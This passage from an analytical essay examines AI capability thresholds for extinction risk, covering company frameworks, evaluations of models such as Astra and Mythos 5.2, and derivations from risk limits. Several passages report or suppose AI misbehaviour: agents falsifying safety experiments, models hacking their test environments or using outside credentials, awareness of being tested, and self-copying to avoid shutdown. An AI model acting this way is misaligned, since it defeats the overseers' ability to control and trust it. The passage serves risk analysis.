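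Cotra argues that AI systems would need to reach this milestone before killing the last person, because otherwise they would stop working. The argument assumes the system needs to outlast humanity. A system indifferent to its own survival wouldn't need to be self-sufficient, and neither would one used by a person who wanted everyone dead, including themselves. Cotra also says people shouldn't wait for the milestone before acting, because AI systems could take control before they reached it.

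In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, put the chance within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate was fifty years. They agreed about much of what software might do but disagreed about other things, mostly physical bodies, repairs, and knowledge that nobody has written down.

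Cotra mentioned production of perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every year, the total built after n years would be

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which comes to about 10 million after ten years and doesn't pass 100 million until the fourteenth. Cotra thinks millions of bodies might sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Lee talked of 100 million or a billion robots. Some of the gap between their dates is therefore a disagreement about how many robots the job takes. The sum also assumes that no robot ever breaks, and Lee's main objection is that they break all the time. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is no substitute for a worker whose body heals.

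Lee also asked what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because the people who run particular machines hold so much of the knowledge. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on that work because it's profitable, and that very capable systems could relearn it by trial and error. She also thought tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, might make humanoid robots unnecessary.

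A milestone short of full self-sufficiency may matter sooner. Cotra imagined thousands of unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI system's instructions, while robots did the rest. Lee agreed that this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would take far more people, possibly tens of millions, because people would have to work at every remote mine and telephone pole. Self-sufficiency also depends on more than a model's abilities. Cotra says a model might have every ability it needed and still die out because people had never put it in charge of enough robots.

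### Building a successor

A model can help build a dangerous model without being dangerous itself. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two thresholds for this role in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

Threshold One is the point at which AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define it by comparing two losses. A company has crossed it if going without AI agents would cost more productivity in software research than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Writing Y for research output, the condition is

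Y(all staff, no agents) < Y(half the staff, with agents)

Companies are unlikely to run this experiment, so they have to estimate both sides of the comparison. The result also depends on how a company has organised its work. A company that has reorganised around agents would suffer badly without them, while another using the same agents might hardly miss them. Clymer and colleagues worry that past this point agents with bad goals could falsify safety experiments, slip dangerous training data into the next model, or use the company's computers for unapproved research.

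Threshold Two concerns speed. A developer crosses it when AI agents can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities under these conditions:

- the improvement is quick, for example within a year;
- it takes less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training at the time;
- it needs no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

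Catastrophic capabilities here are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Fifty million deaths would be about 0.6% of humanity, so Threshold Two would come well before extinction-level danger, which is a sensible place for a warning. The compute limit of a hundred times a frontier training run is generous. That is "little compute" only for a government or one of the largest companies, so a small group could not exploit a model that needed anywhere near that much.

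Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether Threshold Two will ever be crossed. That depends mainly on whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. Suppose AI systems double the quality of their own software in six months. If each further doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about 20 months. If each takes 25% longer, the same improvement takes about 49 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hardware must eventually limit any loop that runs on software alone. A loop in which AI systems and robots also build more chip factories and more robots could run until natural resources became scarce. This loop would start more slowly, and it is roughly how an AI population would become self-sufficient.

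Clymer and colleagues offer no metric for Threshold Two, but they suggest watching the pace of algorithmic progress, how much agents speed up employees in controlled trials, and how quickly models improve on tests of dangerous abilities. They describe both thresholds as tools for communication, not as triggers for action. Import AI said in May 2026 that AI systems were already good enough to automate a major component of AI research, speeding up everyone who works on it. That level of automation could still be well short of either threshold.

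Weapons tests can miss the builder role completely. A developer might remove all dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model would then fail every biological weapons test because it lacks the knowledge. But if it is excellent at AI engineering, someone with enough computing power could ask it to train a new model on unfiltered data, and the new model would have the dangerous knowledge. The builder role can also make elicitation easier. A malicious group that couldn't fine-tune a model well would normally have to hire people who could, but a model that is good at AI research can supply that skill.

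### Three hard cases

**One missing step for an expert team.** Suppose a project has ten steps, and a team of specialists has a 90% chance of completing each of nine steps but only a 1% chance of completing the tenth. Their chance of completing the project is 0.9⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%. A model that raises their chance at the tenth step to 90% raises their overall chance to about 35%. For novices with a 10% chance at every step, the same help raises the overall chance from one in ten billion to nine in ten billion. A trial with novices would show no uplift, and one extra right answer might barely change the score on a long exam, even though that answer could make the specialists 90 times more likely to succeed. If the specialists could have hired someone to do the tenth step, however, the model would only have saved them the cost of hiring.

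**Many copies.** Testers usually examine one agent at a time, but anyone with enough computing power can run thousands. If a single attempt at some task succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real copies of a model are less independent, because they share weights and tend to make the same mistakes, and early failures may alert the defenders. But copies can also divide up work. The simulations by Huang and colleagues include a category in which several AI systems cooperate to get past constraints that none could easily overcome alone, and Chin describes harms from interacting agents that nobody can trace to a single agent. A safe result for one agent therefore doesn't show that a thousand would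 be safe, and the number of agents depends on the budget of whoever runs them.

How dangerous a model is depends partly on society's defences. A model that finds flaws in old software poses little danger where people keep everything up to date, but a lot where hospitals and power companies run systems that nobody has patched for years. Clymer and colleagues say they don't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and they accept that spreading capable models could strengthen defences. They still advise caution once models can rapidly improve to the point of extreme danger, until someone shows that society can withstand the attacks.

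The danger of mass death depends mostly on the weakest defences, because that is where an attack gets through. But an attack that causes mass death may not cause extinction, since one surviving community of several thousand could be enough for humanity to continue. The strongest refuge therefore matters most for preventing extinction. A country that stocked and isolated a few remote settlements could make extinction much harder while leaving the danger of mass death almost unchanged.

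### What the threshold belongs to

All of these cases point to the same answer: the threshold belongs to the model, the user and the world together. Let D(m, u, w) be the probability that user u, with model m, causes extinction in world w over some stated period, and let D(0, u, w) be the probability without the model. The danger the model adds is

D(m, u, w) − D(0, u, w)

and it can change when u or w changes and m doesn't. For an agent acting alone, u drops out, but w still includes the computers it can reach, the permissions people have given it and the robots it could run. For a builder, the most important outside quantity is compute.

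A developer can still write a threshold as an ability of the model, which is convenient because the model is the part it controls. Similarly, engineers post a weight limit on a bridge, but they calculate it for certain kinds of lorry and a certain state of repair. The developer needs to write down what its threshold assumes about how skilled and well funded the users are, how many copies they can run, and what defences they face. If those assumptions stop being true, the developer has to work out the threshold again, even for a model it tested years ago.

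As a model becomes more capable, the danger it poses depends less on who uses it. A weak model is dangerous only to the extent that a capable group supplies what it lacks, whereas a model that could plan, persuade, earn money and do research without help would be dangerous with almost any user, or with none. Conditions outside the model remain important up to a higher level of capability, because even a very capable system needs machines to act through. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up its say over who uses the model and under what conditions, so it should set the threshold for the most capable malicious group likely to get a copy, and for the weakest defences that group is likely to meet while copies remain in use.

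## The thresholds in use and the models judged against them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework listing the model abilities that will lead the company to tighten its safeguards. The frameworks are largely voluntary, and the companies revise them often. Their thresholds describe what a model can do or help someone do, and usually describe that person too.

### The wording of the highest thresholds

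OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at Critical brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

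| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a threat with no human help once connected to equipment |
| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or invents and carries out new attacks given only a general goal |
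| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Automates AI research fully, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots existed. Because this baseline is fixed, the threshold does not drift upwards through a series of slightly better models. But a model can also cross the High threshold while adding little to what people could already get from a competitor's model.

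The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, usually called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, the team could do work that would require hiring one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the AI models of 2023 were available.

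CB-2 specifies who the user is, what they have and what they lack. Most other thresholds leave at least one of these unspecified.

Anthropic has another threshold for models that could do damage on their own initiative. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets. The system must also be capable enough of independent action and deceit that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The threshold depends partly on how people use a model, so the same model could meet it inside an AI company but not on a student's laptop.

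Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They include the ability to help actors with low to medium resources cause mass harm with weapons, to help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to raise that risk, and to automate the work of Google's research teams at a comparable cost. Another level covers manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

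Some of the abilities that matter most for extinction risk have no threshold in OpenAI's main framework. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and help with nuclear weapons each fail at least one of these tests. OpenAI lists them as research categories, which have no High or Critical level. So even a dangerous ability can lack a threshold because nobody has worked out how to measure it.

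### OpenAI's missing rewrite

OpenAI has promised a new framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it needed an approach that went beyond its current one. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and its next large model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold in cyber. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the current framework dates from December 2023.

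The rewrite had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released. These reviews may end up in the new framework. Until the new framework comes out, the April 2025 wording applies.

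At about the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed thresholds of a different kind, which all developers would share. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and would use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to locate it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

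exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

A better scaffold or more thinking time doesn't change a model's perplexity. This makes perplexity attractive but also a flawed measure of danger, because two models could have the same perplexity while one was much more capable as an agent. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its own internal code.

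Altman and Brockman want the first shared threshold to focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

### How large a harm the frameworks and laws name

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) uses the smallest figure. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A training compute threshold determines which models the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with this law and the EU's code of practice, adopts the same figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

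OpenAI sets a much higher bar for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It mentions "millions of deaths" when explaining its Critical threshold for biology. Anthropic gives no number for CB-1, but for CB-2 it has in mind events with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind refers to harm at a "severe scale" but gives no death toll for its levels.

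The gap between one of these harms and the death of everybody can be put in orders of magnitude:

log₁₀ (8.2 billion / deaths)

For COVID-19, the table uses death tolls of 7 million, roughly the number countries reported, and 20 million, which is within the range of estimates based on excess deaths.

| Harm named | Where it appears | Deaths assumed | Orders of magnitude below everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
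| More than 50 deaths | California's law and OpenAI's governance framework | 50 | 8.2 |
| Thousands dead or gravely injured | OpenAI's definition of severe harm | 1,000 to 10,000 | 6.9 to 5.9 |
| Millions of deaths | OpenAI's explanation of Critical for biology | 1 to 10 million | 3.9 to 2.9 |
| COVID-19 or worse | Anthropic's CB-2 | 7 to 20 million | 3.1 to 2.6 |

Even these figures make extinction look closer than it is, because extinction depends on how few people survive. Reducing humanity to a minimal population would take about six and a half successive tenfold cuts. The harm that Anthropic names for CB-2, a pandemic that kills 20 million people, is less than three orders of magnitude short of extinction when measured by deaths. But it would leave 99.76% of humanity alive, which on a logarithmic scale is about a thousandth of the first tenfold cut.

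None of these companies or laws sets a threshold at extinction. The figures are minimums, so a law about more than 50 deaths also covers extinction. Anthropic comes closest to naming extinction, because it gives "existential threats" as an example of the catastrophic risks its policy covers. But the phrase is in a footnote about the policy's scope, and none of the policy's thresholds use it.

There are good reasons to set the line much lower than the ability to kill everybody. A company that waited for a model that dangerous would not act on models that could cause smaller disasters, and confirming the danger would come too late to be useful. But a low line doesn't distinguish between the models above it. Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale, so a model a hundred times more dangerous than the first one to reach Critical would get the same label.

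### Biology: novices, specialists and Claude Opus 5.5

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. They split 153 people into a group that could use models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet, and gave both a series of biology tasks that made up a complete workflow. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

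Many people took this as good news, and it is some evidence that models at that time did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence for anything more precise. The percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the number who succeeded differed by one. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the models runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial showing it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. People with models also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin.

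The models were also old by the field's standards. The UK AI Security Institute's trials of protocol writing suggest larger effects, though on an easier task. There seems to have been no comparable randomised laboratory trial of models from 2026.

A trial with novices is also relevant only to the High and CB-1 thresholds. The higher biology thresholds are about experts, and a model could give a specialist the one idea they lacked even if it were useless to a beginner who can't handle the equipment.

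Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2. This means Anthropic accepts that the model could significantly help people with basic training, but does not think it can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also has to keep its stronger protections in place, including programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, and controls on who can get exemptions from the classifiers.

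Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model but that Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cyber. Anthropic again decided against CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the test results behind this decision from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model.

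In these tests, teams of experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders scored the teams' reports and estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, or 120 hours at eight hours a day. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time allowed without the model.

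But the graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. CB-2 is about replacing a leading specialist, who is valuable largely for knowing which ideas are new and which details matter. A model that does a competent team's reading seven times faster could still be well short of that threshold. The time savings are also estimates by graders and participants, who had no comparison group working without the model.

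Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows which result would have changed it. If 15 working days and 3 out of 10 are not enough, 30 days and 5 out of 10 might or might not be.

### Cyber: GPT-6 Astra at Critical

Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because testers can let a model attack a real program or a copy of a real network and see whether the attack works. The UK AI Security Institute built a range, a practice network that imitates a company's systems. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and a model that fails at one step usually can't reach the steps that depend on it. In results from March 2026, with a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos line, became the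 first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

A long chain of steps demands high reliability. If every step has the same chance p of success, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is p³². Finishing three times in ten corresponds to

p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

or a failure rate of about 4% per step. To finish nine times in ten, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.3%. The institute's range has no defenders who notice the attack and respond, so completing it shows that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened targets, which the range doesn't represent.

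On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated above High.

The reasons came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unreported flaws while doing so. OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both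 and combined them into working attacks.

That is strong evidence, and much more direct than anything available in biology. It doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires a model to do this in "many" critical systems. The published examples are a browser, an operating system and the flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI presumably thinks a model that can break into these could break into many other systems, and it may have more evidence than it published, but it is making a judgement when it generalises from a few systems to many.

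OpenAI concluded that "with the right tools and access" Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. This conclusion therefore applies to the model inside a suitable scaffold. OpenAI got its benchmark results with the access it gives approved defenders, and the ordinary product refuses much of this work.

The verdict is also about capability, not propensity. OpenAI set up tests in which a model facing a very hard task could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests, while Astra, the more capable attacker, never did. A Critical model can therefore be better behaved than a High one, at least under test. Help Net Security reports a similar improvement at Anthropic, where Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios,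 compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic's cyber verdict on Mythos 5.2 shows how much a verdict depends on the wording of the threshold. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 also gets close to the maximum on ExploitBench, and Help Net Security reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in another test. Yet Anthropic says it has not reached the second tier of the company's cyber scale, which requires a model to run whole operations autonomously, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by finding and exploiting flaws, without running a long campaign against people who are trying to get it out. Two models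 of similar ability can therefore get different verdicts from their companies, and a reader who compares only the labels would think that Astra was far more dangerous.

### AI research: twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, provided that much of the doubling plausibly comes from automated research rather than extra staff or computing power.

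Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and also make their methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in effective compute. If the rate of progress is r times the normal one, a year brings an increase of

9ʳ

so a doubling (r = 2) brings 81-fold. The comparison is with the fastest pace that AI developers kept up over at least three generations of models before AI made a significant contribution to the research. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to run, so progress may speed up by much less.

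When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not believe the model's use inside the company was doubling the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence was too close to a doubling for Anthropic to say that. He cites an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as normal, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted the data 100 times, 32 fits gave a value of 2 or more. In the ninefold example, 1.88 corresponds to a 62-fold increase in a year, and the interval runs from 35-fold to 150-fold. METR had just published an estimate of about 1.9 for a later internal model, with values up to 3 possible.

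METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was not certain. According to METR, as quoted by thezvi, the model solved a clear majority of a set of research problems that each represent about a month of academic work.

The day after the release, Anthropic changed its position and told investors that it had met the threshold. It did so in an update to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling, and Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

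This is odd for a capability threshold, since a company can cross it before it has a model with the capability, but it probably suits this particular threshold. According to the same filing, Anthropic may recognise an acceleration only after it has happened, and a rule that required clear measurements over several generations of models would take effect too late to be much use. It also means that, by Anthropic's reckoning, the company has crossed the threshold but Mythos 5.2 has not. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the current models had already met it.

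OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's, so OpenAI could pass Anthropic's threshold and continue for some time before reaching its own. It requires either a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months, or a superhuman research agent. If the normal yearly increase were ninefold, a fivefold speed-up would mean a 59,000-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at Anthropic's threshold.

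### Does crossing Critical say anything about extinction?

A model's cyber ability is limited evidence that it could cause extinction. Of RAND's four requirements for exterminating humanity, cyber ability helps most with control over physical systems. OpenAI gives the hacking of military or industrial systems as a reason for its Critical threshold in cyber. Cyber ability could also help a model copy itself onto other people's computers to avoid being shut down. But it doesn't give a model the objective of exterminating humanity or enable it to repair power stations, and a model that can break into a browser is still far from being able to control a nuclear arsenal.

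An invented example shows how much a verdict like this should change anyone's mind. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 0.1% chance that a new model could cause extinction in somebody's hands. Suppose also that every such model would cross Critical in cyber, and that 10% of all other models would too. Once a model has crossed, the chance that it could cause extinction is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 1%

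This is ten times the earlier figure, but still only 1%. A model that had not crossed the cyber threshold could not be extinction-level, but only because the example assumes that every extinction-level model is good at hacking. A model whose danger lay in biology, or in persuading people to hand over control, might never cross it.

A Critical verdict in biology would be more worrying. OpenAI's threshold there includes new threats that spread easily and kill a large share of those infected, and RAND could neither establish nor rule out the pathogen scenario. Even then, the verdict would concern a threat able to kill millions, and isolated communities would still make extinction difficult.

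The thresholds for AI research aren't defined by deaths, but they may be the most relevant to extinction. Anthropic set its own partly because faster AI research could make all the other threats "develop very quickly". OpenAI gives a similar reason and adds that its oversight could become too weak to keep control of the system. A company that has crossed such a threshold doesn't yet have an extinction-level model, but it has less time before it might have one, and less time to notice. Anthropic's statement to its investors may therefore matter more for judging extinction risk than OpenAI's announcement about Astra, though the statement got much less attention.

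### Why the lines are where they are

None of these companies shows a calculation that derives a threshold from a harm. OpenAI has two frameworks, and the top cyber and biological tiers in its governance framework repeat the Critical wording from the other almost exactly. Yet one framework's definition of harm starts at 50 deaths and the other's at thousands. If OpenAI had derived the threshold from the size of the harm, a harm at least twenty times larger should have led to a different threshold. More likely, OpenAI's staff wrote down abilities that seemed alarming, which they were well placed to do, and the numbers came from somewhere else.

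Outside critics have said for some time that the thresholds are loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, called the thresholds moderately worrying, especially in cyber, and complained that the framework contains very little about the tests themselves. It also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to a Critical model. The framework only requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. When Astra arrived 16 months later, OpenAI had to work out those safeguards while the model was in development. It paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls.

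Another post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted that OpenAI had dropped the Low and Medium levels of its first framework. OpenAI could reasonably reply that every new model was at least Medium, so the lower levels no longer affected any decisions. The post argues that they still let people see a model moving up the scale towards the top. With only two levels, a model can improve for a year without its label changing.

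The sharpest criticism is that the companies rely too much on judgement. thezvi says that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks that most of the decisions have been good. The companies don't really deny relying on judgement. OpenAI describes its decisions as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

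Anthropic has also rewritten its thresholds while its models were getting close to them. It clarified the threshold for AI research in April 2026 and revised the one for new weapons in May, saying that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" (both changes are listed in its August *Risk Report*, 2026). The changes may well be improvements, and the CB-2 wording is precise. But a company that can change a threshold as its own model approaches it has to do more to convince outsiders that the threshold is meaningful.

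Replacing judgement with a fixed score would be a mistake. OpenAI had to rebuild ExploitBench within months because the model might have seen the answers, and a threshold of 90% on the old version would have measured memory as much as skill. Companies could still write down, before they test a model, which results would change their verdict, and publish this with the results. They would still be free to use new tests, but would find it harder to explain away an uncomfortable score.

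The thresholds are defined by abilities, and sometimes by a number of deaths, but none gives the probability of those deaths at which a company would decide to stop. Readers therefore can't tell from them how much risk a company is willing to accept.

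## From an acceptable risk of extinction to a capability threshold

A company that releases a model accepts some chance of disaster, even if nobody has written down how much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should first define the level of risk they will accept, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it. A risk threshold might be, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

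Getting from an acceptable risk of extinction to a capability threshold takes three steps. First, somebody chooses the risk limit. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to extinction and gives a probability for each stage. Finally, they set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would pass the limit unless the company added safeguards, and testers check models against it. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide what new requirements to impose on power plants.

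### Why start from risk, and why not rely on it

The main attraction of a risk limit is that it applies to the harm itself. It also lets people compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. A company that sets each capability threshold separately might tolerate a hundred times more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing. If a company sets the risk limit before it finishes a model, it can't later call whatever risk the model poses acceptable.

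Koessler and colleagues also thought that AI companies in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and neglected how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too loose, but it can also make it too strict if hardly anyone is in a position to misuse a capability that is dangerous in principle.

They still don't want decisions to rest on risk estimates alone, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the probability of a rare disaster is hard to estimate in any field. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points, so nobody has all the relevant information. A strict limit on estimated risk also rewards a company for producing a low estimate, which the uncertainty makes easy to defend.

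For now, they recommend that companies make decisions mainly with capability thresholds, and use risk estimates as one of several considerations in setting those thresholds. An estimate above the limit could also have direct consequences short of a ban, such as requiring the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. If the estimates improve, companies could give them more weight.

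### The chain from attempts to extinction

For extinction, the simplest useful risk model has three factors:

R = n × p × q

The yearly risk of extinction, R, is approximately n × p × q, as long as the result is small and the attempts are independent. Here n is the number of serious attempts in a year to cause a catastrophe of the relevant kind, p is the chance that an attempt sets off the catastrophe when the attacker has the model, and q is the chance that the catastrophe, once set off, ends in extinction.

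Elicitation changes p by making the model more useful to someone who is already attempting mass murder. It doesn't make people more willing to try, or isolated communities less isolated. So p has to be estimated with the model elicited as fully as such an attacker's means allow. The factors aren't perfectly separate, though. News that a model gives good advice might tempt more people to try, which would raise n, and a model that could help attackers reach the last survivors would raise q.

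Here is an invented example. Suppose a regulator accepts an extinction risk of one in a million a year, ten groups make a serious attempt each year, and one success in 10,000 would end in extinction. The highest chance of success the regulator can allow is

p = 0.000001 / (10 × 0.0001) = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If one success in 100 would end in extinction, the allowance falls to

p = 0.000001 / (10 × 0.01) = 0.00001

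or one in 100,000. The model, the attackers and the limit are the same in both cases, but the second threshold is a hundred times stricter.

| Chance that success ends in extinction (q) | Highest chance of success allowed (p) | Successful attacks this would permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | One in 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One a century |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | One a year |
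| 1 in 10 million | Any | Ten a year |

If extinction is as unlikely a result of a successful attack as in the bottom row, a model that guaranteed success to every attacker would still meet the limit, even though the world could suffer ten catastrophes a year, each perhaps killing millions. An extinction limit therefore can't be the only limit, and in practice a limit on mass death would often be stricter.

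The table also shows how a company could game the calculation. The company can test p, at least roughly, but nobody can check q. If an analyst argues q down from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the threshold becomes a hundred times looser even though no safeguard has improved. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate parts of an estimate to separate assessors, so that no one person can steer the total. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

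Two further choices affect the answer. The example treats the whole risk as the model's doing, but attackers might have some chance of success without it. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the limit to the added risk. If the groups already had a one in 2,000 chance, and n and q stayed the same, the first allowance would become

1/2,000 + 1/1,000 = 3/2,000

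A company therefore has to say what it is comparing its model with. If every company counts its competitors' models as part of the existing danger, each one can claim to add very little while the total keeps growing.

The other choice is how many models share the limit. American rocket-launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If ten developers had to share a limit of one in a million, each could have one in ten million, and the allowance in the first example would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

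### From a test score to a probability

The chain gives a highest permitted p, but testers measure scores, so somebody has to estimate p for each score to finish the derivation. The threshold is then the lowest score at which p exceeds the permitted maximum.

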